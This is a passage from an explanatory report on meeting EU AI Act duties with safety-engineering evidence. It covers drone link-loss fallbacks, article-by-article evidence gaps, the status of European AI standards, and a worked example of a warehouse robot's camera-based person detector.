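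When the signal returns, the drone should continue its fallback, show the pilot where it is and what it will do next, and hand over control only when the pilot deliberately takes it. If it immediately responds to whatever position the pilot's controls are in, it may turn away from a safe landing.

EASA's new definition of Level 3A doesn't account for much of this if it relies on a remote person who steps in after an alert. The alert has to travel over a link too. When that link fails, the person knows only that contact is lost and can't intervene, so a 3A drone operates as a 3B drone during the interruption. EASA should therefore require any 3A aircraft that depends on a radio link to meet the 3B safety requirements for the longest possible interruption, including the whole flight to a safe landing if the link never returns.

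## Using safety-engineering evidence to meet AI Act duties

Manufacturers of robots, cars and aircraft already keep safety files with hazard analyses, fault tests and accident records. Much of this can also support compliance with the AI Act. The main gaps are where the Act protects more than physical safety, and where the evidence is based on the assumption that people wrote the software line by line.

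*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods for checking them. It distinguishes *controls*, such as confirming that a backup component exists, from *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. Five of its seven methods for robustness are tests, including stress tests and deliberate fault injection, but all seven for human oversight are controls. An assessor who used only this list would confirm that an operator can take over, but would not measure how many operators do so in time.

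The table pairs each duty with the closest engineering work. "Full" means that good work supplies nearly all the evidence, "partial" means that the provider has to add something, and "absent" means that a typical safety file contains nothing suitable. These ratings are judgements about usual practice, and a particular company's file may be better or worse. Human-factors validation means testing a machine with representative users. A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

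| Duty | Engineering work | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: identify risks to health and safety | Hazard analysis | Full | It covers foreseeable use and misuse, provided it includes hazards without a fault |
| Article 9: judge the remaining risk | Comparison with a risk target | Partial | A company can meet its target and still leave out a feasible safeguard |
| Article 9: fundamental rights | None | Absent | Hazard analysis deals with injury and damage |
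| Article 10: data governance | Data-set requirements | Partial | They address gaps that affect safety, but may not compare results for different groups of people |
| Article 12: logging | Event recorder | Partial | It records collisions and detected faults, but often not the errors that the system failed to detect |
| Article 14: stopping | Tests of stop functions | Full | They measure whether the machine reaches a safe state, if engineers have defined one for each situation |
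| Article 14: understanding and monitoring | Human-factors validation | Partial | Tests with alarms do not show whether people notice errors without one |
| Article 15: faulty components | Fault injection and redundancy analysis | Full | They show what the machine does when a part fails |
| Article 15: errors of a learned model | Fault injection and redundancy analysis | Partial | A network can be wrong when every part works |
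| Article 17: quality management | Safety management system | Partial | It covers responsibilities, reviews and changes, but often not data management |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Safety management system | Partial | It collects accidents and faults, but seldom tracks a model's accuracy |
| Article 73: incident reports | Safety management system | Partial | It covers injuries, but not infringements of fundamental rights |

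Articles 17, 72 and 73 apply to the provider as well as its product. Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, data management and contact with authorities, among other things. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 73, it generally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Near misses do not count, so a good safety management system may record more events than the provider must report. The provider should still use near misses in its Article 72 monitoring.

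### Where the evidence does not fit

Safety targets normally concern injuries. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard for Article 9 from the official European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, also counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm, but lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable.

A single target for the injury rate can hide discrimination. Suppose a fleet of robots injures one person per ten million hours, which is within its target, but everyone injured was wearing a headscarf because the training images contained hardly any headscarves. A company that has to protect fundamental rights cannot treat these injuries like any others, as it would if it checked only the overall rate.

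Not every robot needs a long assessment of fundamental rights. The main way a warehouse robot can harm people is by hitting them, which the hazard analysis covers, so the assessment can focus on whether the robot protects all workers equally well and, if its cameras film them throughout their shifts, what happens to the footage.

Meeting a target may not be enough for physical safety either, because Article 9 also requires feasible design improvements. A robot might meet its performance level with one camera when adding a second at little cost would halve the number of people it fails to detect. That robot could comply with the machinery standard and still fall short of Article 9.

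Requirements are harder to trace when behaviour is learned. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "stop if the scanner detects an object within two metres" to the code that implements it and the test that checks that code. With a neural network, the engineer can trace "detect every person" only to the training data and the test results.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft standard on logging, uses *traceability* in a more achievable sense. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A company can meet this requirement with version numbers, sensor data and outputs, without explaining the network's weights. If the logs show only that a network missed a person, investigators also need the training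 data and further tests to find out why.

Updates can make existing evidence obsolete, because failure-free operating hours count only for the version that was running. A company that installs a new network every month may never collect enough hours for any version.

An update also reopens the legal assessment if it is a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe future updates in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. This is sensible for retraining a network on images from a new warehouse, but the tests need fresh images. If engineers correct a network after seeing which test images it got wrong, it will do better on those images without necessarily doing better in the warehouse.

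Planning ahead does not help if a system changes during use in ways that nobody can trace. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk software agents that drift in this way cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The same reasoning would apply to a robot that keeps learning without a record of what has changed.

### Legal routes that avoid double work

Article 8(2) lets a company whose product falls under both the AI Act and a Section A law combine the testing, reporting and documentation for the two. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality management. The maker of a surgical robot can add AI risks to the risk file it already keeps under medical device law. It must still meet every requirement of both laws, so the combined file has to cover fundamental rights even if the old one did not.

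The Commission's new power under Article 2(13) goes further because it lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the other law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. A medical device rule on fault tolerance might replace part of Article 15, since both protect patients from injury, but it is unlikely to replace Article 10's requirement to look for discriminatory data.

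Article 2(13) does not cover Articles 72 and 73, so the Commission cannot use it to limit monitoring or incident reporting. Article 73 itself requires makers of medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires them to report injuries.

Joint standards under Article 40(2) could save the most work, because one test procedure could then serve both laws. A recital of the EU's 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to request such standards "without undue delay". They are supposed to build on AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Only one had been cited by late October 2026, so joint standards on robustness or oversight are unlikely to arrive soon.

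The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to use Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due a month later. Manufacturers on the product route will then have 11 months before their duties begin on 2 August 2028, which is not long for a company that has to collect new training data.

A combined file saves less work if two organisations have to assess it. The amendment lets notified bodies under Section A laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months, under certain conditions, before they need a separate designation under the AI Act. But this period began on 27 July 2026 and ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties apply. A surgical robot maker should therefore check early whether its notified body plans to apply for the designation.

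These routes apply to warehouse robots only indirectly, because machinery is in Section B. The planned machinery requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the articles that contain the first three routes, so the Commission could include equivalent routes in them. Article 2(13) does not apply because it covers only Section A laws.

### How far the European standards have come

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each AI standard after publication and submits it for citation in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the Act. Compliance with a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity with the articles that the standard covers. The table shows the status of the main standards in autumn 2026, with drafts marked "prEN".

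| Subject | Article | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Submitted for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted for comment in May 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Still in development in October 2026 |
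| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Submitted for comment in May 2026 |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Still in development in October 2026 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that this standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

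EN 18286 covers how a company in any sector organises its work, but it does not set the performance a robot must achieve. A company could follow the standard carefully and still sell a robot that fails to detect people. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

The drafts on human oversight and robustness matter more for the machine itself. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the German consultation dates for the oversight draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes this draft, too, as not specific to any sector, so the draft will probably not state how many seconds a surgeon or driver needs to intervene. prEN 18281, a supporting draft on evaluating computer vision, may be more useful for person detection than either the oversight or the robustness draft.

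The standards are late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two organisations had agreed in October 2025 on exceptional measures to speed up the work. Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive vote at the comment stage. This saves time but removes a later chance to correct mistakes.

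The target for the logging standard was the end of 2026, but its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. If the logging standard takes as long, the presumption of conformity will be available from early September 2027, three months before the duties begin for listed uses such as traffic-signal control.

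Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November. The request is reasonable because the Act leaves so much detail to standards. Until the Official Journal cites the other standards, providers can use the drafts as a guide but have to show directly that they meet the Act's articles.

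### A person detector from hazard to evidence

For example, a robot might carry shelves through a warehouse at 1.5 m/s. A laser scanner near the floor stops the robot when it detects someone's legs. A worker standing on the lowest level of a rack and leaning into the aisle is above the scanner's beam, so the manufacturer has added a camera and a neural network that detect people and trigger the same stop. The network has a safety function. This example assumes that it also meets the third-party condition and is high-risk, and that the new machinery rules closely follow the AI Act.

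#### The hazard and the target

The file begins with the hazard analysis for Article 9, for which engineers normally use ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. AI Standards Hub's *CEN European Committee for Standardization* lists an accompanying report, ISO/TR 22100-5, on the implications of machine learning. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management distinguishes between a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. Here, the hazard is the moving robot, and the risk scenario is that the network fails to detect the leaning worker. The hazardous situation is that the robot keeps driving towards her, and the harm is a crushed arm or chest.

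The camera, network and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the robot then needs another second to stop at 1.5 m/s². If the worker moves towards it at 1.6 m/s, the distance formula for robots gives

1.6 × (0.3 + 1.0) + 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.75 ≈ 3.3 metres.

The network therefore has to detect her at least 3.3 metres away, before any allowances.

Suppose the manufacturer allows one dangerous failure per million hours, and each robot meets a person above the scanner's beam once every 100 hours. The network may then miss at most one such person in 10,000. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Thirty images of the same worker count as one encounter, because the network's errors on them are not independent. The real requirement would be stricter, because this calculation assumes that the camera and brakes never fail.

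#### Data and fault tests

Article 10 also requires the manufacturer to examine its data for bias, whereas many safety files would report only the overall result. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 encounters involve workers who wear headscarves. Even if the network detects the worker every time, the data show only that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of such workers, a limit a hundred times higher than the one for the whole workforce.

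Recording another 30,000 encounters for every group would be expensive. The manufacturer could instead film volunteers in the same positions with and without a headscarf, and check whether the network's confidence falls. A few hundred such recordings can reveal a serious difference, although they cannot prove a miss rate of one in 10,000 for each group.

Staged recordings also avoid the need for labels that reveal real workers' religion, which are sensitive personal data. The new Article 4a allows providers to use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but it is not among the provisions that apply to Section B products. A robot maker therefore probably cannot rely on it.

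For Article 15, engineers deliberately cause faults by covering the lens, freezing the image and delaying the network's output. Every 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.31 metres to the required distance, so a 0.3-second delay raises it from 3.3 to about 4.2 metres. A frozen image is worse because it may keep showing the network an empty aisle. The robot should check each image's time stamp and stop if no new image arrives. An existing file may contain such tests for the scanner but not for the camera and network.

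#### Logs and supervision

The existing event recorder probably has a serious gap, because if it saves data only when the network detects a person, it will never save the cases in which the network misses one. CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging covers such cases by counting the absence of an expected change as an event. The robot needs triggers that do not depend on the network, such as contact with its bumper, a worker pressing the stop button, or a disagreement between scanner and camera. When one of these occurs, it should keep the preceding images and the software version. If the harm is irreversible, the draft requires the company to keep logs until it can identify the harm and its cause.

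The file will normally show that the stop button works, which covers part of Article 14. It may not show whether a supervisor would notice that the network has become less reliable, for example because dust on the lens has cut its detection range to two metres. To test this, the manufacturer could place a film over the lens during a simulated shift and count how many supervisors take the robot out of service. If few do, the robot should measure the loss of contrast itself, slow down and show the supervisor why it has slowed.

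#### After the sale

The safety management system needs a procedure for releasing new versions of the network, which Article 17 would require, and a way to measure the network's accuracy in use, for Article 72. The scanner can provide an easy check on accuracy, because whenever it detects legs within the camera's view, the network should also have detected a person. The manufacturer can count the disagreements, have someone review the images, and decide in advance how many misses would lead it to slow the fleet. If the robot seriously injures someone, the same records would help the manufacturer establish whether the network contributed within Article 73's 15-day limit.

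This check covers only people whom the scanner can also detect. A rising miss rate would be an early warning, but a low rate would not prove that the network detects workers who lean out of the racks, so the manufacturer still has to test this separately in each new type of warehouse and after each change to the network.
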